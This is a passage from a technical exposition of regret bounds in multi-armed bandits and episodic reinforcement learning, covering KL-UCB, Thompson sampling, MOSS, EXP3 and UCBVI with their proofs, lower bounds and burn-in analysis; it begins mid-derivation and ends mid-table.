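$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)]\,\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)]}{n}\Big)\ln\frac{n}{n-\mathbb{E}'[N_a(n)]} - \ln 2,$$

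where $\mathbb{E}'$ is the average in the other world. Arm $a$ is the best there, so a consistent learner plays the other arms fewer than $n^\alpha$ times, and the logarithm is at least $(1-\alpha)\ln n$. Letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero gives the theorem. The argument also works for rewards other than 0 and 1. The relevant divergence is then the smallest one between the arm's distribution and any permitted distribution with an average above $\mu^*$. If there is no such distribution, for instance because the best arm already pays the maximum every time, the bound disappears. Change of measure is still in regular use: *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) applies a version of it to problems in which several arms tie for best.

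### Early in the run

The theorem does not rule out a regret below 26 at 100,000 plays, because it concerns the limit of a ratio and not the regret at any particular $n$. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) reports 50,000 simulated runs of up to 20,000 plays with the same two arms. The KL-UCB algorithm played the worse arm significantly fewer than $22.5\ln n$ times. This is consistent with the theorem because the lower-order terms were still large.

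Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz saw the same thing with six arms whose success probabilities ranged from 0.005 to 0.05. Regret at first grew almost linearly, and it did not attain the asymptotic bound except in extremely long runs. They showed that the correction to the leading term is negative and of order $\ln\ln n$. The leading term, of order $\ln n$, outgrows this correction so slowly that the correction matters for a long time.

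Garivier and colleagues also proved a bound that holds early in learning. If the learner plays the best arm at least as often, on average, as random choice would, then in its first $n$ plays it chooses arm $a$ at least $n/(2A)$ times on average, for every $n$ up to $1/(8\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*))$. With mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, this covers only the first two plays. With mean rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, it covers about the first 620, and on average at least a quarter of them must go to the worse arm. Regret grows logarithmically only after this linear phase and a transition period, and they warn that many applications may never get that far, especially with many arms.

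### KL-UCB

An algorithm can reach the Lai–Robbins constant by building its confidence intervals from the KL divergence. Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB plays the arm with the highest value of

$$\max\big\{q\in[0,1] :\; N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a,q) \le \ln t + c\ln\ln t\big\}.$$

The KL-UCB index is the highest average reward that the data have not yet ruled out. If an arm gave a reward of 1 in 80 of 100 plays, its KL-UCB index at $t$ = 1,000 with $c = 0$ is about 0.92. UCB1 gives the same arm an index of 1.17, which is higher than any possible average reward.

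Once the estimates are accurate, an inferior arm's index exceeds $\mu^*$ only while $N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ is below roughly $\ln t$. KL-UCB therefore stops playing the arm, apart from rare returns, at about the number of plays that Lai and Robbins showed to be necessary. With $c = 3$, the finite-time theorem is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)] \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)} + C_1\ln\ln n + \frac{C_2(\varepsilon)}{n^{\beta(\varepsilon)}} .$$

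With the constants from the proof and the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the bound for arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 after 100,000 plays is about 850 plays of the worse arm, more than three times the leading term of 259. The $3\ln\ln t$ in the index accounts for about 165 of the difference. Garivier and Cappé recommend dropping it in practice, although the proof needs it. Each play of the worse arm loses 0.1 on average, so the bound on regret is about 85, still less than a tenth of Theorem 1's bound for UCB1.

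Part of that improvement can be had by shrinking UCB1's bonus. With a bonus of $\sqrt{(\ln t + 3\ln\ln t)/(2N_a)}$, the same analysis gives a leading term of $\ln n/(2\Delta^2)$, or $50\ln n$ plays in the example. The rest of the drop, from $50\ln n$ to $22.5\ln n$, comes from KL-UCB's better intervals. KL-UCB's advantage is larger when rewards are rare, as with clicks on adverts. Garivier and Cappé tested ten arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.1 and three each with probabilities 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The leading term of regret there is about $17\ln n$ for KL-UCB and $65\ln n$ for UCB1 with the smaller bonus.

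The theorem holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, because rewards of exactly 0 or 1 are the most spread out for a given average. With less variable rewards, KL-UCB keeps this guarantee but is no longer optimal. In a test with rewards from truncated exponential distributions, it did clearly worse than UCB1-Tuned, which estimates the variance. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) gives a version that adapts to any distribution with finitely many possible rewards.

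### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 method uses no confidence intervals. For rewards of 0 or 1, the learner starts with a uniform distribution over each arm's success probability. After $s$ successes in $m$ plays of an arm, that arm's distribution becomes Beta$(s+1,\,m-s+1)$. At each play, the learner draws one random value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest value. In the shop where 55 of 100 visitors bought from the top version of the page and 9 of 20 from the bottom one, the method would show the next visitor the bottom version with probability about 0.2.

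After $m$ plays of an inferior arm, the chance that its random value exceeds $\mu^*$ is roughly $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}$. This falls to $1/t$ when $m$ reaches $\ln t/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$, the Lai–Robbins number again. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, turned this into a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1 and a single best arm. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$R_n \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a(\ln n+\ln\ln n)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)} + C(\varepsilon,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_A).$$

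The proof had taken almost eighty years, partly because the reasoning behind UCB1 doesn't apply to Thompson sampling. UCB1's index for the best arm is almost never below the true average, whereas a random draw for that arm is too low about half the time. A run of low draws could leave the best arm with few plays, so its estimate would stay poor. Kaufmann and colleagues had to show separately that this is rare. They proved that for some power $b$ between 0 and 1, the probabilities that the best arm has had at most $t^b$ plays by time $t$ have a finite sum over all $t$.

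The term $C$ does not grow with $n$, but it depends on the unknown averages and can be large, so the theorem is less useful for predicting regret in advance than its leading term suggests. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues found that Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB. Other algorithms also reach the constant, including the index Lai proposed in 1987, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* recounts. All these algorithms keep average regret low by exploring as little as possible, so rare runs can have very large regret.

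### Two worlds too close to tell apart

The Lai–Robbins bound applies to a fixed problem as $n$ grows. But the gap is unknown before learning starts, and it might be too small to detect in $n$ plays. To find the worst case, we choose the gap as a function of $n$ and use a change of measure to bound the regret from below.

In the first world, arm 1 gives a reward with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and every other arm with probability $1/2$. At least one of these other arms, $b$, gets no more than $n/(A-1)$ plays on average. The second world is identical except that $b$ gives a reward with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. The learner's regret is at least $\varepsilon n/2$ if it gives arm 1 at most half of its plays in the first world, or more than half in the second.

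To avoid both losses, the learner has to tell the worlds apart, and only plays of $b$ help. Each contributes a divergence of about $8\varepsilon^2$, for a total of at most about $8\varepsilon^2n/(A-1)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the worlds by at most the square root of half that total, which is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{n/(A-1)}$. Setting $\varepsilon = \tfrac14\sqrt{(A-1)/n}$ makes this difference 1/2. The probabilities of the two mistakes then add up to at least 1/2, so the two regrets add up to at least $\varepsilon n/4$. In one of the worlds, regret is at least

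$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{8} = \frac{\sqrt{(A-1)\,n}}{32}.$$

The approximation of the divergence is accurate when $n$ is much larger than $A$. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* proves a slightly stronger version, $\sqrt{An}/20$, by comparing many worlds instead of two. For two arms and 100,000 plays, this lower bound is about 22, while UCB1's worst-case guarantee is about 3,035, so the constants in the two bounds are far apart.

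This bound holds at finite $n$ and does not assume the learner is consistent. But it shows only that each learner has regret this large on some problem, and that problem changes as $n$ grows. A learner can therefore have logarithmic regret on every fixed problem and still have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt n$.

Thompson sampling comes close to this rate. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{An\ln n}$. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm for regret averaged over problems drawn from the learner's own starting beliefs. They showed that this average is at most $14\sqrt{An}$ whatever those beliefs are. The bound guarantees little if the beliefs are badly wrong about the actual problem.

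### MOSS

In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, removed the logarithm from the worst-case bound with a small change to UCB1. Their algorithm, MOSS (minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case), uses the index

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\max\{\ln(n/(A N_a)),\,0\}}{N_a}} .$$

UCB1's logarithm grows with the total number of plays. In MOSS the logarithm shrinks as the arm itself gets more plays, and the bonus is zero once the arm has had its equal share, $n/A$. With two arms and 100,000 plays, the bonuses at the end of the run would be:

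| Plays of the arm | UCB1 bonus | MOSS bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.517 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 50,000 | 0.021 | 0 |

The hardest gaps are around $\sqrt{A/n}$. Detecting one takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2 = n/A$ plays, and by then the logarithm in MOSS is close to zero, whereas UCB1 still has a factor of $\ln n$. A smaller bonus raises the risk that the best arm's index falls too low. The chance that this index ever falls $\Delta$ below the arm's true average is of order $A/(n\Delta^2)$. Such a failure could add $n\Delta$ to the regret, so the risk adds about $A/\Delta$ to the expected regret, which is at most $\sqrt{An}$ for gaps of at least $\sqrt{A/n}$. Smaller gaps cannot add more than $\sqrt{An}$ either.

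Audibert and Bubeck proved that their algorithm's regret is at most $49\sqrt{An}$ on every problem. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but because the constant is 49, it improves on UCB1's general worst-case bound only after about $10^{32}$ plays. They report that careful tuning reduces the constant to 5.7, which makes the bound about 2,550 for two arms and 100,000 plays.

MOSS needs to know $n$ in advance. Its instance-dependent bound also has an extra factor of $A$, and Audibert and Bubeck expected UCB1 to do better when the gaps are fixed and the run is long. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) combines the KL-UCB and MOSS indices and is optimal in both the instance-dependent and worst-case senses. MOSS and its relatives also make it harder to analyse the data afterwards, for example to report how well a treatment works. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*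 (2025) proves that under these algorithms the number of plays of each arm does not settle near a predictable value, although it does under UCB1. In simulations, standard confidence intervals computed from the resulting data did not contain the true averages at the stated rate.

### Rewards chosen by an adversary

All of these guarantees assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent can choose any rewards between 0 and 1 at every play, and regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single arm over the whole run and the learner's total reward.

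A learner that uses no randomness, such as UCB1, can do very badly here, because an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict every choice. When the learner is about to play arm 1, the opponent gives a reward of 1 to arm 2 and 0 to the rest. When the learner is about to play any other arm, the opponent gives a reward of 1 to arm 1 and 0 to the rest. The learner earns nothing over $n$ rounds, while always playing the better of the first two arms would have earned at least $n/2$.

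EXP3, which stands for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, avoids this by choosing at random. It keeps a running estimate $\hat L_a$ of the total loss of each arm, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. After playing an arm that it had chosen with probability $p$, it adds the observed loss divided by $p$ to that arm's estimate and nothing to the others. An arm with a 10% chance of selection thus has its loss counted ten times over on the occasions when the learner sees it, which makes the estimate correct on average. EXP3 then picks the next arm with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta \hat L_a}$. With $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln A/(nA)}$, its expected regret is at most

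$$\sqrt{2An\ln A}$$

for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance. If the opponent reacts to the learner's earlier choices, the theorem bounds only a weaker form of regret.

For two arms and 100,000 plays, this bound is about 527. It also applies to random rewards, and it is lower than the 921 that Theorem 1 gives for UCB1 with a gap of 0.1. UCB1's bound becomes smaller only after about 380,000 plays. But EXP3's regret is not much lower on easy problems. Audibert and Bubeck note that their version, which keeps a minimum probability on every arm, has regret of order $\sqrt{An}$ even when one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. They also found a randomised algorithm, INF, that removes the $\sqrt{\ln A}$ factor from the bound. The adversary can choose random rewards, so the $\sqrt{An}/20$ lower bound still applies, and the best worst-case rate is of order $\sqrt{An}$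 with or without an adversary.

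## UCBVI: optimism in episodic reinforcement learning

A learner that acts at random will try every arm of a bandit regularly, but in an episodic problem it may never reach the states that matter. Consider a lock with two buttons and a code of 20 presses, where each episode is one attempt to open it. At each position, the correct button moves the lock to the next position, and the wrong button jams it until the next episode. The only reward is 1 for completing the code. Random pressing succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about once in a million episodes.

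*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this "combination lock" to show that ε-greedy, which is slow in bandits, can need about $2^H$ episodes when choices build on one another. Before the first success, no button has earned a reward, so an ε-greedy learner has no reason to prefer any of them. The same problem affects Q-learning, a standard method that updates its value estimates after every step. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues note in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) that with ε-greedy exploration and estimates that start at zero, Q-learning's regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps until that number is exponential in $H$.

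A learner that knew how the lock worked, however, would fail at most 20 times, because one wrong press at a position reveals the correct button there. It would have to repeat the presses it had already worked out, which teach it nothing new, to reach a position where it could learn something. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for choosing actions based on the information they make available later as well as what they reveal immediately.

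### The algorithm

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, get deep exploration by adding bonuses to the rewards and then planning as usual. Their algorithm is called UCBVI, for upper confidence bound value iteration, where value iteration is the backward calculation of values from the last step to the first. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it does three things:

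1. For every state, action and step, it counts its visits so far, $N_h(s,a)$, and the fraction of them that led to each next state, $\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)$.
2. Starting from $\bar V_{H+1} = 0$, it works backwards through the steps and computes
$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad \bar V_h(s) = \max_a \bar Q_h(s,a),$$
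where $b_h(s,a)$ is the bonus. An action that it has never tried gets the maximum value, $H$.
3. It plays one full episode, always taking the action with the highest $\bar Q_h$.

In the lock, the total reward cannot exceed 1, so we can cap the values at 1. Suppose the learner has found the first seven correct buttons but has tried neither button at position 8. Both buttons at position 8 have value 1. The correct button at position 7 has always led to position 8, so its value is also 1, and by the same reasoning so is the value of each earlier correct button. The wrong buttons lead to a jammed lock, whose estimated value falls as failed attempts accumulate. Once the wrong buttons have a value of, say, 0.4, the learner presses the seven correct buttons and tries something new at position 8. If each bonus affected only the choice at its own position, a learner that had tried both buttons at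 position 1 many times would have no reason to prefer the correct one.

The medical example has random transitions. Suppose 90 patients have had the standard drug, after which 18 were well and 72 were still ill. Another 10 have had the strong drug, after which 7 were well and 3 were worse. The estimated values are 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the standard drug and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for the strong one, so the standard drug looks better, although the strong drug is better. The second visit is worth between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta = 0.05$ gives margins of 0.14 and 0.43. Adding these margins as bonuses raises the values to 1.24 and 1.43, so the next patient gets the strong drug.

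Planning takes little compute: with two actions, ten states and ten steps, one backward pass needs only about 2,000 multiplications. UCBVI gives untried actions the highest possible value, whatever they might do. This is a safety concern because the algorithm eventually tries every action, including any harmful ones, in any state that it keeps visiting.

### Optimism by backward induction

The proof of the regret bound first shows that the estimates are optimistic, meaning that $\bar V_h(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$ for every state and step. We write $P_hV$ for the average of $V$ over the next state, and $Q_h^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards.

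After the last step, both $\bar V_{H+1}$ and $V_{H+1}^*$ are zero. Now suppose that $\bar V_{h+1} \ge V_{h+1}^*$ in every state. If $\bar Q_h(s,a)$ equals the cap $H$, it is at least $Q_h^*(s,a)$, because no policy can earn more than $H$. Otherwise,

$$\bar Q_h - Q_h^* \;=\; b_h + \hat P_h \bar V_{h+1} - P_h V_{h+1}^* \;\ge\; b_h + (\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*.$$

This is at least zero if the bonus is at least as large as the error $|(\hat P_h - P_h)V_{h+1}^*|$. Then $\bar V_h \ge V_h^*$, and the same argument applies to step $h-1$.

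The learner does not know $V^*$, but it only needs to know that the values lie between 0 and $H$. Since $V^*$ is a fixed function that does not depend on the data, $\hat P_hV_{h+1}^*$ is an ordinary average of $N_h(s,a)$ observations, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of

$$b_h(s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2N_h(s,a)}}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{SAHK}.$$

The small $\delta'$ makes every interval hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all states, actions, steps and possible numbers of visits.

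UCBVI bounds the error in a single number, the average value of the next state. The earlier algorithm UCRL2 built a confidence region around all $S$ transition probabilities together, which made its regret bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

### Regret along the path taken

Because the estimates are optimistic, the regret of episode $k$ is at most $\bar V_1 - V_1^{\pi_k}$, the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. The policy always takes the action that maximises $\bar Q_h$, so $\bar V_h$ and $V_h^{\pi_k}$ refer to the same action and the immediate rewards cancel:

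$$\bar V_h - V_h^{\pi_k} \;\le\; b_h + (\hat P_h - P_h)\bar V_{h+1} + P_h\big(\bar V_{h+1} - V_{h+1}^{\pi_k}\big).$$

The last term is the same overestimate one step later, averaged over the next state. Applying the inequality again at each step until the end of the episode gives

$$V_1^* - V_1^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big(b_h + (\hat P_h - P_h)\bar V_{h+1}\Big)(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

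The average is over paths that the learner's own policy produces, not those of the unknown best policy. An episode can therefore have large regret only if the learner is likely to pass through places with large bonuses or errors, and each such visit adds data there. For example, if the lock jams at position 8, the learner loses one attempt but also reduces a bonus there.

Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function does not apply to the term $(\hat P_h - P_h)\bar V_{h+1}$, because the learner computed $\bar V_{h+1}$ from the same data as its transition estimates. The proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* instead bounds the term for every possible value function at once. This is simple, but it brings back the factor of $\sqrt S$, and the regret bound becomes order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ up to logarithms.

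Azar and colleagues avoid that factor in the leading term by splitting the error in two. The part with $V_{h+1}^*$ in place of $\bar V_{h+1}$ is no larger than the bonus. The other part, $(\hat P_h - P_h)(\bar V_{h+1} - V_{h+1}^*)$, is a product of two quantities that both shrink with data.

Ignoring logarithms, the estimate of a transition probability $p$ after $N$ visits is off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$. For next states with $pN \ge H^2$, this error is at most $p/H$, so together these states add at most $1/H$ of the average overestimate at the next step. The overestimate therefore grows by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$ per step, and less than $e \approx 2.72$ over the whole episode. A rarer next state can be overvalued by as much as $H$, but it adds at most $H\sqrt{p/N} < H^2/N$. Up to $S$ such states add at most $SH^2/N$ in total, which shrinks faster than the bonus and contributes only a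 lower-order term to the bound.

### Counting visits

It remains to add up the bonuses. If the learner takes an action in a given state and step $m$ times, the factors $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; 2\sqrt m .$$

There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and they share $HK$ visits. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are equally spread, so

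$$\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{SAH \cdot HK} \;=\; 2H\sqrt{SAK}.$$

Each Hoeffding bonus has another factor of $H$ from the range of the values, so the total is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK} = \sqrt{H^4SAK}$, up to logarithms. Two of the four powers of $H$ under the root come from that range. Another comes from having $H$ steps per episode, and the fourth comes from learning the transitions separately at each step.

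The regret formula averages over the paths a policy might produce, whereas the count uses the paths the learner followed. The random difference between them adds a term of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$, which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

### Bernstein bonuses and total variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for next-step values that range all the way from 0 to $H$, even if they hardly vary. Bernstein's inequality uses their variance instead, and leads to a bonus of the form

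$$b_h(s,a) \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_{h+1})\,L}{N_h(s,a)}} + \frac{HL}{N_h(s,a)},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm and the variance is over the next state. In the lock, each button always has the same effect, so the variance is zero and the bonus shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

To add up the main part of these bonuses, Azar and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_{h+1})}{N_h}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{N_h}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\mathrm{Var}(V_{h+1})}.$$

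For each combination of state, action and step, the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows only logarithmically, so the sum of $1/N_h$ is of order $SAH$ up to logarithms. Crudely bounding the variance by $H^2$ at each of the $HK$ steps would give a total of $H^3K$. The result would again be $\sqrt{SAH \cdot H^3K} = \sqrt{H^4SAK}$, which is no improvement over Hoeffding.

However, the variance cannot be large at every step of an episode. For a policy $\pi$, define the surprise at step $h$ as

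$$D_h = r_h + V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1}) - V_h^\pi(s_h),$$

the change in the total reward that the policy can expect for the episode. Whatever has happened so far, the next surprise is zero on average, so surprises at different steps are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. In that sum, the intermediate values cancel and leave the actual total reward minus $V_1^\pi(s_1)$. Therefore

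$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(V_{h+1}^\pi)\Big] \;=\; \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big) \;\le\; \frac{H^2}{4},$$

because the total reward lies between 0 and $H$. This is the law of total variance. With 20 steps, the variances add up to at most 100, while the largest variance at each step taken separately would allow 2,000. If a coin toss at the first step decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, for example, the variance at that step is about 90, and at all the later steps it is zero.

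The variances therefore sum to order $H^2K$ over $K$ episodes instead of $H^3K$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH \cdot H^2K} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$. If the lock's code doubles in length to 40 presses, random play takes about a million times longer. $H$ doubles and $S$ roughly doubles, so this leading term of the regret grows only about fourfold.

The learner can't compute the variance of $V^*$, and the variance of its own estimates can be too small. Early on, all the next states may have the maximum value $H$. The variance of $\bar V$ is then zero however much $V^*$ varies, so a bonus based on it might not preserve optimism. Azar and colleagues added a third term to the bonus to cover the difference between the two variances. They justified it by proving, with another induction, that the overestimate at a state visited $N'$ times at a given step is at most of order $H^{3/2}SL\sqrt{A/N'}$.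 Chen and colleagues use a simpler bonus without the third term. If the constant in front of $HL/N$ is large enough, raising the estimated values of the next states cannot lower $\bar Q_h$, and the backward induction works as before.

### The 2017 theorem

Azar and colleagues assumed that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so their algorithm pools the visits from all the steps of an episode. With Bernstein bonuses, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

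$$\text{Regret}(K) \;\le\; 30L\sqrt{HSAT} + 2500H^2S^2AL^2 + 4H\sqrt{TL}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}.$$

The first term comes from the bonuses and the errors they cover, the second mostly from rare next states, and the third from the randomness of the paths. When $T \ge H^3S^3A$ and $SA \ge H$, the first term is the largest, up to constants and logarithms, and the bound becomes $\tilde O(\sqrt{HSAT})$. With Hoeffding bonuses, the bound is $20HL\sqrt{SAT} + 250H^2S^2AL^2$.

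Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, found two slips in these statements. Both bounds appear to lack the factor $e$ that comes from multiplying the overestimate by $1 + 1/H$ at every step, which would turn the 30 into about 82. The original also gives $T \ge HS^3A$ as a condition for the Hoeffding bound to simplify to $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAT})$, where its own appendix supports $T \ge H^2S^3A$. Neither slip changes the rates. Drago and colleagues also reduced the bonuses and proved a corrected Bernstein bound,

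$$\text{Regret}(K) \;\le\; 24eL\sqrt{HSAT} + 616eH^2S^2AL^2 + 4eH\sqrt{TL}.$$

### Two rates that look different

The 2017 rate is $\sqrt{HSAT}$, whereas the derivation with separate counts for each step gave $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. Part of the difference is notation, because $T = HK$ makes the first rate equal to $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. The remaining factor of $\sqrt H$ appears because the problem is harder when the transitions can differ by step, since the learner can't use what it observes about an action at step 3 to predict the effect of the same action at step 4.

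An algorithm designed for unchanging transitions can still solve the harder problem if we make the step part of the state. "Ill at the first visit" and "ill at the second visit" then count as two states. As Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, explain, this multiplies the number of states by $H$. Replacing $S$ by $HS$ in $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ gives $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The full set of rates, ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, is:

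| Bonus | Same transitions at every step | Transitions that may differ by step |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} = H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt{H^4SAK} = \sqrt{H^3SAT}$ |
| Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^2SAK} = \sqrt{HSAT}$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAK} = H\sqrt{SAT}$ |

The rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ appears in both cases, as the weaker rate for the easier problem and the stronger rate for the harder one. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard et al., 2020) gives matching lower bounds, so the Bernstein rates have the right order in both cases, up to logarithmic factors.

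Making the step part of the state would increase the lower-order term to $H^4S^2A$. Chen and colleagues analyse step-dependent transitions directly and get a smaller term, $H^3S^2A$, because only $S$ next states are possible at any one step. Their leading term dominates once $K$ is of order $S^3AH^3$.

### When the bound becomes useful

Conditions like $T \ge H^3S^3A$ leave out constants and logarithms, which are very large here. With three states, three actions and five steps per episode, the condition holds after 2,025 episodes. In the corrected bound of Drago and colleagues with $\delta = 0.05$, the lower-order term $616eH^2S^2AL^2$ alone is about 640 million after a million episodes, although regret cannot exceed 5 million by then. The bound first falls below the maximum possible regret after about 300 million episodes. The leading term exceeds the other two combined after a burn-in of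 about 1.3 billion episodes.

The algorithm itself learns much sooner. Drago and colleagues ran it for up to a million episodes on randomly generated problems of this size and on others with ten steps per episode. Its regret was far lower with Bernstein bonuses than with Hoeffding bonuses. With Hoeffding bonuses, regret began to show sublinear growth only in the million-episode runs. MVP, a later algorithm with a better bound for small $K$, also did much worse than the Bernstein version.

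These results do not isolate the benefit of using variances, because the constants in the two bonuses also differ greatly. The original Hoeffding bonus is $7HL/\sqrt N$, with $L$ outside the root. In the five-step problem with a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $156H/\sqrt N$, so the bonus alone exceeds the largest possible value until the learner has tried an action in a state about 24,000 times. After 50,000 visits, the original Bernstein bonus is below $10H/\sqrt N$ even when the variance is at its maximum. The third term of the Bernstein bonus stays at its maximum throughout a million-episode run, because reducing it takes hundreds of millions of visits.

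A comparison of two Bernstein versions shows more directly how much constants matter. Drago and colleagues tested both on RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer must keep swimming against a current to reach the best reward, with five states and ten steps per episode. Reducing the leading constant in the bonus by a factor of $\sqrt2$, along with smaller cuts elsewhere, lowered the regret by a factor of 1.87. The RiverSwim results average only four runs and the results on random problems only ten, so they give little information about rare bad runs.

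## Reaching the best possible rate in episodic problems

UCBVI's regret grows like $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, up to logarithms, when the transitions may differ from step to step. Domingues and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a better rate. For every algorithm and every $K \ge HSA$, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\,\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

This lower bound contains no logarithms. Every upper bound contained them until October 2026, and most also have extra terms that stay larger than the leading term for a very long time.

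### A bandit inside an episode

The problem that forces this much regret is in effect a bandit with a number of arms proportional to $HSA$. One example has 8 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. The learner starts in a waiting state, which it can leave at any of the first six steps. It then reaches a junction, where its four actions lead to four different rooms. In the room, it picks one of four actions and moves to a good state or a bad state, with probability 1/2 each, and stays there until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 at each of the last 12 steps, and there are no other rewards.

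One combination of departure time, room and final action raises the chance of reaching the good state to $1/2+\varepsilon$. There are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations, and each episode tests only one. Finding the right one takes on the order of $96/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so a learner with $K$ episodes cannot reliably find it if $\varepsilon$ is around $\sqrt{96/K}$. It then loses $12\varepsilon$ in most episodes, for a total on the order of $12\sqrt{96K}$. In general, the number of combinations is proportional to $HSA$ and the reward at stake is proportional to $H$, so the lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{HSAK} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$. If the transitions must be the same at every step, the right combination cannot depend on departure time, and the lower bound falls to order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$.

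Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{\sqrt{H^3SAK},\, HK\}$ that holds for every $K$. Their basic problem has two states. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. Every action in the rewarding state has a probability of about $1/H$ of moving the learner to the other state, and at each step one action is slightly safer than the rest. The learner therefore faces $H$ separate bandit problems, each of which takes a long time to solve because these moves are rare.

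### What the short formulas leave out

With $S=10$, $A=4$ and $H=20$, the rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ is about $566\sqrt K$, which drops below $20K$, the largest possible regret, after 800 episodes. The published bounds need many more episodes to become useful. The table below combines the logarithms that Zamir and colleagues found in each algorithm's bound with the lower-order terms listed in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the burn-in for this example, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

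| Algorithm | Leading term as $K$ grows | Other terms, without logarithms | Burn-in in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log K$ | $H^3S^2A$ | $3\times10^7$ |
| EULER (2019) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log^3 K$ | $H^3S^{3/2}A(\sqrt S+\sqrt H)$ | $2\times10^8$ |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK\log K}+\sqrt{H^3K\log^3K}$ | $H^{33/4}S^2A^{3/2}K^{1/4}$ | $3\times10^{43}$ |
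| MVP (2021) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log K$ | $H^2S^2A$ | $8\times10^4$ |
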